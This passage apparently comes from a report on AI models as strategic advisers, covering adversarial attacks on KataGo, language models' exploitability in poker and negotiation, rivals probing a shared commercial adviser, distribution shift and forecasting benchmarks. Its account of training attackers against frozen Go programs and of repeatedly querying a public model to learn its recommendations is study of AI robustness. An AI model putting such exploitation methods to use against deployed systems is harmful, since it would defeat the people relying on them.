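In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go programs were already far better than the best human players. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, with both sides improving together. The researchers froze KataGo and trained only its opponent, which could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

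Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search for much longer reduced the problem, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

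KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. However, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that attacker further and brought its win rate back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had. They next ran nine rounds of training, alternating between an attacker and a defender. The final defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker with less than 5% as much training as the defender beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. A program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, had the same weakness.

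Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the odd positions a different opponent would create. Their defences did make attacks harder. But a program far better than any human at a game with fixed rules still has weaknesses like this, so a high average level of play does not guarantee that a program will hold up against an opponent who searches for them.

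Such weaknesses may matter less when the opponents are people with ordinary resources. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online war game with hidden information. On a ladder with 14,616 players, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings while it was playing, even though its opponents had weeks to look for a flaw. Unlike the Go researchers, however, they presumably could not train software against a private copy of it.

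People don't share KataGo's blind spot, since a novice can learn to defend the ring from a short explanation, but they have others. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel mobilised in May, at great expense, and no attack came. When Egypt prepared for a real attack in October, Israeli military intelligence still rated war unlikely the day before it began.

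The human weakness differs from the program's in two ways. First, Egypt could not repeatedly test its plan on a copy of the Israeli cabinet, as an attacker can with a program. Second, a person who has fallen for a trick will usually watch for it afterward, whereas KataGo kept falling for the same one until its developer retrained it. This second advantage helps only those who get another chance, and a government in a novel crisis may not.

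### Poker with and without help

KataGo learned from playing Go, so its failures do not show how a text-trained model would cope with a clever opponent. Poker experiments with language models provide better evidence. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. The models received only a written description of each hand. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) later used the same opponent but gave the models rules written by experienced poker players. Software identified the situation and gave the model only the relevant rules, and the model then chose from a short list of reasonable actions.

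| Player | Help | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | −136.2 | Provost and colleagues |
| A player who always folds | None | −64.6 | Provost and colleagues |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion | Built for poker | −19.4 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3 | None | −16.0 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | None | −13.2 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Experts' written rules | −5.7 | Li and colleagues |

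GPT-4 would have lost less by folding every hand, and GPT-5.3 came out less than three years later. In 2017, four leading human professionals lost to Libratus, a program built for poker, by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus was a different opponent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that losing at this rate to a near-equilibrium program doesn't prove poor judgment by human standards.

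The rules, written by experts with years of playing experience, cut three models' losses by 49% to 61%, which also bears on the claim that text cannot carry expertise. A player who only followed the rules would be weak, so the models added something when they applied them. Some of the unaided models' mistakes were more basic. Even GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by thinking that two cards were of the same suit when they weren't.

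These scores are poor evidence of how exploitable a model is, because the program does not adjust to its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, and would look perfect on this kind of test. Provost and colleagues expect language models to be highly exploitable because they vary their play too little. When an opponent opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so anyone who noticed could fold whenever it raised. The researchers based this expectation on the models' choices and did not train an attacker to confirm it.

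Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found more extreme rigidity in three small models playing five simple games with hidden information. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where good play depends on what the player sees, the model always took the same action. The researchers also asked each model, in a separate request, to estimate what its opponent was hiding. The models chose a best response to their own estimates 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. These models have 12 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones, and an estimate made in a separate request may not be the one the model acted on. Still, a model that can describe an opponent correctly may not act on that description.

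Skill at one game is also a poor guide to skill at another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran tournaments between leading unaided models as of February 2026, including 900,000 hands of poker. In each run of 100 poker hands, the models saw every earlier hand, including cards that players normally keep hidden, so that they could learn one another's habits. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker, gaining 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2. But Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess, with GPT-5.2 well behind, and was among the best at Werewolf, a game of bluffing and persuasion. Because every model saw the same history, the poker totals do not show how much any of them gained by adapting.

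Training on a particular game can help even a small model. *Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such training made a model with 4 billion weights less exploitable than the other methods compared in two miniature versions of poker, though its exploitability was still well above zero. Language models can also build a specialist program to play for them. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), model agents wrote and trained a program that rivals top players of the strategy game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. When the same models made the decisions themselves, they played far worse and too slowly for a live game.

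### Diplomacy and trading

The board game Diplomacy is closer to statecraft. Seven players make and break alliances through private messages, then move their armies at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how Cicero combined a language model with strategic reasoning, inferring other players' beliefs and intentions to predict their moves. Meta also trained Cicero on a large collection of human games and gave it a separate planning system, so its success doesn't show what an ordinary chatbot can do.

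*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models without that training. Each played France in 20 games against the same opponents, and between 6% and 14% of their orders contained errors. When players could not talk, OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points. When they could negotiate, the gap shrank to 0.65, which could easily be chance. Moving armies better was evidently not enough to do better in games with negotiation. Both models are now old, and the test did not include human players.

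In a live market, it is harder to tell skill from luck. In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Two made money and four lost it. A single run that short cannot rank the models reliably, because luck could account for the differences between them. It is also a poor test of how models handle opponents who adapt, because accounts of that size are too small for other traders to bother studying. If a fund moved billions on a model's advice, its rivals would have a strong incentive to predict its trades.

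### Learning about an opponent during play

One classic way to adapt is fictitious play. The player counts how often her opponent has made each move, assumes that those frequencies will continue, and chooses the best reply, with a little random noise so that she does not become predictable. In simple repeated games, her expected total shortfall compared with the best single strategy in hindsight is guaranteed to grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. The bound on her average shortfall per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

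Counting does not work in conversation, because people rarely say exactly the same thing twice. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the counting with a language model that reads the record of past negotiations and imitates the opponent. In one of their games, a seller bargains with a buyer. The seller's costs are 43, the buyer can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. At each turn, the negotiating model generates five strategies and writes a message for each. It plays out each message against the imitated opponent and sends the one that led to the best result.

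Without this help, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for 20 rounds with a full record of what had happened, and their results stayed mostly flat. The simulation helped every model tested. On the paper's reward scale, it added 3.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4 as a buyer, 4.8 for Llama 3.3 and 10.0 for Qwen3. It was the best method in 11 of 12 comparisons across these three models. Telling a model to do all the steps in its own reasoning usually helped less. So these models seem to have the abilities needed to adapt, but software has to organise them.

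An opponent's learning also makes results harder to interpret. If a company changes its pricing and its profits fall, the change may have been a mistake, or a rival may have improved in the same month. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in an auction with four bidders, each a language model with its own written rules. Each bidder has a private value *v* for the item, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. At equilibrium, everyone bids 0.75*v*. If the other three do so, a bid of *b* wins with probability (*b*/0.75)³, so the expected profit is proportional to (*v* − *b*)*b*³, which is largest at *b* = 0.75*v*.

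The models started by bidding 0.9*v* and revised their rules over 15 generations. In the ordinary method, each model rewrote its rules after looking at its own results, and the group drifted away from equilibrium, to an average distance of 0.133. The alternative method compared each proposed rule with the current one in 64 simulated auctions against saved versions of the rivals, and adopted it only if it earned clearly more. This group ended at a distance of 0.057, and its four bidders together made about one change per generation instead of four. A search for profitable replies to the final bidders also found less to gain (0.010 compared with 0.049), a rough sign that they were harder to exploit. In a second game, in which four firms choose how much to produce, the advantage was smaller (0.065 compared with 0.077). Changing less often may explain part of the result, since a bidder that never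 changed would not drift either.

Adapting by switching between models has worked less well so far. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested selector programs that chose which of ten openly available models to use in each of 300 rounds. The best selector used Thompson sampling, a method that favours models with good results so far but keeps trying the uncertain ones. In a game about setting production levels, it could not match the best single model, even against a fixed opponent.

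When the opponent also had an adaptive selector, plain Thompson sampling scored 72.4 out of 100 on a combined measure of profit and cost. Versions designed to forget old results, which should suit a changing opponent, scored 65.9 and 63.1. A language model that chose by reflecting on past rounds scored 40.9, largely because it was expensive to run. The researchers ran each match-up only once, so the exact order may not hold.

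All these methods learn from many rounds against the same rivals, real or simulated. A new crisis may allow only a few exchanges, which would give a human negotiator as little evidence as a model. But the negotiator may have dealt with the same foreign minister for ten years, and a model can use that history only if someone gives it the record.

### When the opponent can question the same adviser

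Opponents can buy a widely sold AI adviser and learn what it tends to recommend, which they can't do with a private one. Suppose a navy can guard one of two straits, and a smuggler picks one to sail through. If the navy chooses at random, the smuggler gets through half the time. If it follows a commercial model that recommends guarding the northern strait in 80% of such cases, the smuggler can buy the same model, describe the situation to it a hundred times, and discover this pattern. He can then sail south and get through 80% of the time.

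The Go attackers had this kind of access. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker has it whenever he can run a copy of the program, such as when it is sold to the public. A rival can also study a human adviser's speeches and past decisions, but he can't test her on a thousand hypothetical crises without her noticing.

A government could give its adviser secret information so that a rival who questions the same model gets different answers. This protects the government only to the extent that the secrets change the advice and the resulting action doesn't reveal them. GPT-5.3's cards were secret too, but it tended to raise only with the best ones, so an observant opponent could have inferred what they were. A government could also train its own private version of a model, but that may not be enough, because the original Go attack worked on programs that the attacker had never trained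 against.

Randomising is the strongest protection in theory. If the navy guards each strait at random half the time, the smuggler gains nothing by knowing the odds. A model should probably not do the randomising itself, because research cited by Kingston and colleagues found that language models randomise with a bias. It could recommend probabilities and leave the draw to a random number generator. When Kingston and colleagues let their small models choose words slightly more randomly, cases of completely fixed behaviour fell from 16 to 5 out of 46, but more varied play does not necessarily follow the right probabilities.

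The protection is also weaker outside zero-sum contests. Few leaders would decide at random whether to escalate a war, and being predictable can help with deterrence. A rival who questions a government's AI adviser and learns that it always recommends defending an ally may decide not to attack.

Using several models helps only if they have different habits, and the evidence on that is mixed. In chess games run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, models from five companies all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring attack also beat five other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which separate teams had built. But Mammadli and colleagues found large differences within one family of models when they tested Chicken, a game in which each side hopes the other will swerve. One of IBM's Granite models took the aggressive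 option in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger Granite model never took it.

These results come from games, and none of them measures how much a real rival gains by questioning a shared adviser. Researchers could test this by letting one side in a negotiation consult a copy of the other side's model beforehand. They could repeat the test with secret briefings, random draws or a mixture of models to see how much each reduces the rival's gain.

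## Conditions that change

Advice can fail when the conditions it was based on change, even if no rival is studying the adviser. A forecaster with a good record may still forecast well after some changes, but others make that record worthless.

### Two kinds of change

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. The model has learned that 2% of salaried borrowers default and 10% of self-employed ones. Nine in ten past borrowers were salaried, so 2.8% of all borrowers defaulted. The bank then opens a branch in a town where half the borrowers are self-employed, and 6% of the borrowers there default. The mix of cases has changed, but the rule linking evidence to outcomes still holds, so the model still gives each borrower the right chance of default. Its predictions would be wrong only if it had seen too few self-employed borrowers to learn their default rate.

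Now suppose the government ends a tax break, and 30% of self-employed borrowers default, though their applications look the same as before. This time the rule linking applications to defaults has changed, and the model's risk estimate is wrong for every self-employed borrower, even though its training data included thousands of them. If *x* is the evidence and *y* the outcome, the new branch changed P(*x*), how often each kind of evidence turns up, while the end of the tax break changed P(*y* | *x*), the chance of the outcome given the evidence. A loan officer who had read about the tax break could have seen trouble coming, because the rule often changes when something the forecaster was not recording changes.

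A low error on past cases gives some protection against a change in the mix of cases but none against a change in the rule. Suppose two worlds have identical histories, but the next troop build-up leads to war in only one of them. A forecaster with a perfect record sees the same evidence in both, so she must give the same probability *p* of war. Her Brier score will be (1 − *p*)² in the world with the war and *p*² in the other, and whatever *p* she picks, at least one of these is 0.25 or more. To guarantee a lower error, any forecaster, whether a general or a language model, has to assume something about how far the rule can change, and past cases alone cannot justify that assumption.

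### The loss nobody can avoid

Mathematicians can work out how much a decision-maker must lose if there is a limit on how much conditions change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi introduced such a limit, called a variation budget, in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013). The simplest version of their result is in a later paper, *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014). A player chooses one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds and sees only the reward from the option she chose, which lies between 0 and 1. The average reward of each option can change between rounds. The variation, *V*, is the sum of the largest change in any option's average between each round and the next. If one option's average rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while the others stay the same, that adds 0.4 to *V*, whether the rise is spread over many rounds or happens in a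 single round.

The player's regret, *R*, is how far she falls short of someone who always knew which option was best at that moment. Besbes and colleagues proved that in the worst case, for any way of playing that cannot see the future,

R ≥ C · (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where *C* is a fixed number that does not depend on the other quantities. Dividing by *T* gives an average loss per round of at least C · (KV/T)^(1/3). In a world that never changes, good methods push the average loss towards zero as the rounds go by. If conditions keep changing at the same rate, *V* grows in step with *T*, and the average loss stops shrinking however long the player practises. The 2013 paper covers choices along a continuous scale, such as setting a price. There the unavoidable regret grows as V^α · T^(1−α), with α equal to 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the problem.

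The proof divides the rounds into blocks. In each block, one option, picked at random, gives a higher reward than the rest, but the difference is too small for any player to reliably identify that option before the block ends. The better option is then picked at random again, so everything the player has learned is useless.

The cube root comes from a trade-off between averaging more results and using only recent ones. Suppose the player estimates an option's value by averaging its last *n* results. Chance throws this estimate off by roughly 1/√*n*, which shrinks as she includes more results. But if the true value drifts by *v* each round, the oldest results are out of date by about *nv*, which grows as she includes more. With a drift of 0.001 a round, the two errors are equal at 100 results, and each is 0.1. If conditions change eight times as fast, the best number of results to average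 falls to 25 and each error doubles to 0.2. Old cases and long experience are therefore less useful in a fast-changing field.

The bound applies to people as well as models because it assumes nothing about how the player thinks. It describes the worst case among all patterns of change within the budget, so it need not limit a minister who knows something about how conditions will change, such as that a treaty expires on 1 January. Sceptics who believe that experienced people have such knowledge would have to show it for the crisis in question. A model might have it too, since treaties are public.

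### When people respond to the policy

In that mathematics, the options change independently of what the player does. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic policy is different, because people adjust their behaviour when they expect a new policy.

The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of surprise inflation, because employers find labour cheap and hire more. People expect inflation of 2%. In years when it reaches 4%, unemployment is 4%. An economist who studies the record will find this pattern and may advise the government to hold inflation at 4% permanently. Workers and employers then come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays higher than before. The pattern in the data was real, but it depended on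 people expecting 2% inflation, and the policy changed what they expected.

Lucas concluded that equations fitted to past behaviour cannot reliably predict the effects of a new policy. He wanted models based on people's goals and knowledge, which should be more stable when the policy changes.

Acting on a forecast, unlike merely scoring it, can change the pattern the forecast relies on. Suppose a model has learned that a rival usually backs down when a government calls up its reserves. This worked in the past because governments called up reserves rarely and at great cost, which showed they were serious. If a government now calls up its reserves whenever the model recommends it, the rival will come to treat call-ups as routine. A human adviser who relied on the same pattern would also make it less reliable, but a popular model could weaken a pattern faster because many governments or investors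 might act on it in the same month.

### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

Most tests of AI forecasting ask yes-or-no questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) instead asked models to forecast quantities in situations where fast growth may suddenly stop. Models with greater general capability tended to make worse long-range forecasts in these situations, though this finding depends on how the forecasts are scored.

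For each question, a model was asked to give the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value the model thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. The model loses a tenth of the gap between that value and the outcome if the outcome is lower, and nine tenths if it is higher, since a higher outcome should happen only one time in ten.

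Suppose there are 500 cases of a disease. A model whose 90th percentile was 2,000 loses 0.1 × 1,500 = 150 points, while one whose 90th percentile was 200,000 loses 0.1 × 199,500 = 19,950. Both models may well have given a 30% chance of more than 1,000 cases. On that yes-or-no question, both would get a Brier score of 0.09, even though the second model gave a 10% chance of more than 200,000 cases.

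The full measure, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *z* or less, *y* is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

### Growth that suddenly stops

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasting with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and go to war. The software stops each game at turn 60 and writes a report of about 300 lines on every civilisation's money, territory and past. A language model reads the report and forecasts the position 30 to 210 turns later. The game then continues to produce the answers, which no model can have read in training. Researchers can also reload a saved game,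 change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and see what difference it makes.

Nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely could read the reports with almost no trouble. But their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The rival civilisations follow fixed rules, so forecasting would presumably be even harder against opponents who adapt.

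Merrill and colleagues ranked up to 29 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks, and compared this ranking with how accurately the models forecast quantities. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. In Freeciv, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02).

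The reversal appeared in all four quantities that often fall in the game: money, territory, population and number of cities. Treasuries, for example, dropped more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds. The reversal did not appear in the number of technologies, which cannot fall, or in the overall score.

To find the cause, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model that moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered. New infections depend on how many people are already infected, so cases grow exponentially at first. A public health measure later cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, and cases peak and decline. The AI models received 60 days of the rise as unlabeled numbers. As a control, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. More capable models did worse on the epidemics and better on the straight lines,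 even when the drop was permanent, so a sudden fall alone does not cause the reversal.

The kind of growth matters when a forecast extends a trend. If a disease has 100 new cases a week and the number doubles weekly, following the trend for 30 weeks gives more than 100 billion new cases a week. If the number rises by 100 each week instead, it reaches 3,100. In the study, more capable models detected exponential growth more readily and raised the 90th percentile of their forecasts to follow it, while the 10th percentile barely changed. When the growth stopped, their forecasts missed by a huge margin.

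They then turned to real data, again without labels.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Freeciv | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | Up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | Up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
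| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew that the growth trend had broken, so these results cannot show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence of that because they cover all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season before the vaccine, including mild years. However, the measles result depends on a few models. Without the three from the French company Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

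Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for recent American seasons and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither differs reliably from zero. The researchers had specified in advance that the effect requires faster-than-linear growth, and even the worst influenza epidemics in their data overshot far less than severe measles outbreaks. The result fits their explanation, though the historical half of the test included only seven models.

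Whether the more capable models did worse depends on the score. When the researchers turned the same Freeciv forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, the correlation became positive, at +0.50 for the four quantities that can fall. For measles at 16 weeks, outcomes should have fallen below the models' 90th percentiles 90% of the time. They did so only 21% of the time for the average model, but the more capable models came closer to 90%. A more capable model would have been better for an official who needed to know whether cases would exceed a hospital's capacity, but it could have led an official who ordered supplies in proportion to the forecast to make a ruinous mistake.

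### Scale, extra training and reasoning

More capable models differ from less capable ones in many ways at once, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used the base model and a version further trained on instructions and human feedback, each at 70 billion and 405 billion weights. All four continued lists of numbers representing 100 artificial epidemics.

At 210 days, the further training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and in 63% for the bigger one. In the median case, it raised the smaller model's error by a fifth and multiplied the bigger model's by 34. Size alone also increased the error, since the bigger base model's typical error was about 22 times the smaller one's. On straight-line series without a drop, the further training never made the error ten times larger. Training meant to make models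 more useful can therefore make this fault worse. The experiment can't show which part of that training is responsible, because Meta does not publish the steps separately.

All the models in the study predate those of autumn 2026, and the most capable was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the runs on epidemics, prices and other series, the researchers set models that can reason at length before answering to reason as little as possible. They did not do this in Freeciv, where the 11 models that reasoned by default showed a stronger reversal than the whole group (−0.56 against −0.42). With so few models, the −0.56 could still be chance (p = 0.073). When the researchers reran part of the measles test on three strong models with reasoning switched on, the models' long-range scores barely changed. More reasoning therefore did not fix the problem in those models, but it has yet to be tested on newer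 ones.

### Knowing about a crisis and forecasting it

A model given only numbers is at an unfair disadvantage, because it cannot tell, for example, that they describe an epidemic that will run out of people to infect. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with labels. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the city removed the reversal for house prices, and labels reduced it for measles and the artificial epidemics. Labels made no difference for hyperinflation. A general warning that the trend might not continue helped somewhat with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

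The COVID-19 result may reflect memory more than judgment, since a model told the country and date could recall how the wave ended. But memory should have helped with hyperinflation too. The researchers asked four models what had been happening in each economy at the time, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly described the crisis. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle forecasts were about seven million times too high.

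In this case the model had learned the relevant knowledge from text but did not use it. Most sceptics describe a different fault, and this one may be easier to fix, because software could force a model to give a separate probability that the trend will break. Similarly, small models in the card games did not use their own estimates of what an opponent was hiding.

Nobody has run the same test on enough people to say whether they would do better. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, only ten people answered 24 Freeciv questions about quantities, and their combined forecasts did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a minister may make the opposite mistake and respond too late to an epidemic that keeps growing.

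### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a case where growth continued and forecasters underestimated it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the proof to Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

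A forecast of 5% earns a poor Brier score, 0.90, when the event happens. One such miss does not show bad forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, and errors that are all in the same direction are hard to attribute to luck. He adds that some experts do not think there is a problem to explain.

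The 5% figure was reasonable given the historical record. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years, or 4% a year for the whole profession. But that rate came from a time when only people could make serious attempts, and the record contained little sign that this had changed. AI forecasters, which by then did as well as the best people on ordinary questions, made the same mistake, perhaps because they relied on much the same record.

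This makes it hard to correct the errors on epidemics and prices with a simple instruction to distrust growth. A forecaster who followed that instruction would have done better on Brazilian inflation and even worse on AI. She needs a reason to think that a particular trend will stop, such as a shortage of people left to infect, but in a new situation people and models alike may not know the reason until afterwards.

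### Updating a model after its training

Pre-training ends months before most people use a model, so the model may have learned a rule that no longer holds. A search tool can partly correct this, because recent reports can change the model's answer even though its weights stay fixed.

Suppose an adviser believes that one troop build-up in ten leads to war, but sees a 10% chance that conditions have changed and half of them now do. It puts the chance that the next build-up leads to war at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14%. It then finds reports of three recent build-ups, two of which led to war. The chance of exactly two wars in three is 2.7% at the old rate and 37.5% at the new one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, raises the chance that conditions have changed from 10% to 61%, and the forecast for the next build-up rises to 34%.

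Three reports were enough because the adviser had already given the new rule some chance of being true. If it had given the rule no chance, it would not have changed its view however many reports it read. Retrieval also works only after somebody has noticed the change and written about it, and a government can plant misleading reports for its rivals to read. In the first hours of a crisis, a model may find nothing new unless an official passes on what she hears from the embassy.

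### Finding the rules by acting

When nobody has written down the new rules, they have to be learned by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small computer games that test this ability. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has a few controls, but is not told what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player has to work out both by exploring, and then plan. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

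People can solve all the games. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%, and the foundation wrote that models' reasoning was still tied to what they already knew about a subject. By July the best score on the games held back for testing was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model kept losing track of what it had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept that reasoning and summarised older material to make it fit. The ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up to compare companies fairly.

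Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further without changing any model's weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their system scored about 99% on the published games, although they let a second model replay any game the first did badly on and kept the better result.

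The next generation of models needed less help. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that in September the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also carry its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning carried over, and lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Faisal reports that in the standard set-up Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

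These scores are strong evidence that a model can do more than repeat old patterns after its training ends. They also show that an adviser's memory can matter as much as the model. A ministry that starts a new conversation for every question could lose much of the model's ability to learn as the crisis unfolds.

The games may have become more familiar to models since March, because developers can train them on the published games and on imitations. The foundation suspects this happened with the two earlier versions of its test. Google's Gemini 3 once used the colour code from those versions in its reasoning, although its instructions contained only numbers and did not name the test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the critic Gary Marcus called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected it to work best where answers can be checked.

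The games are also far more forgiving than a crisis. Nothing changes until the player acts, every action has a visible result, and some games have an undo button. In a crisis, a government can find out whether a rival will fire on a ship only by sending one. Neither an experienced leader nor a model can test many ideas about the new rules this way before having to rely on one.

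## Forecasting single events

Forecasting events that have not yet happened is the best available test of whether a model can judge a situation that its training text does not settle. A government cannot try out a war to see how it would go, but it can ask an adviser how likely one is and check the answer later. A model asked about July 1914 may remember what happened. To forecast whether a ceasefire signed this week will last until spring, it has to reason from the evidence so far, as a person does, because nobody has yet written down the outcome. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves, and that the success or failure of a forecast gives new evidence about the justification.

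The test is limited to questions that somebody has written with a definite answer, and most of these resolve within weeks or months, so it misses the slow effects of an alliance or of sanctions. An official who reads a finished forecast also misses what she might have learned by making it. Harford compares this to having a chatbot write an essay, which may be excellent even though the person who asked for it has not thought the subject through. He cites research by Tetlock and two colleagues which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to make people less politically polarised.

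### ForecastBench and its two kinds of question

ForecastBench, a leading live test, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that models cannot have learned the answers in training, because they are forecasting events that have not happened yet.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, taken from four platforms where people bet on or forecast events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A typical market question is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

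Dataset questions suit machines because a forecaster can do well by looking up a lot of data and calculating how often similar events happen. Market questions often call for judgment about a one-off event, so the institute considers them the better test of human-like skill. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* that many market questions are really dataset questions. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to doubt the machines, but readers can check this point themselves.

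ForecastBench reports results on an index:

Index = (1 − √B) × 100

Here B is the average Brier score, adjusted for how hard the questions were. Always answering 50% gives a score of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9. When Harford looked in the autumn of 2026, the typical superforecaster also scored 68.9, which is closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect one. The best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, ordinary people averaged 62.8, and standard language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61.

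### Likely parity, with an old human record

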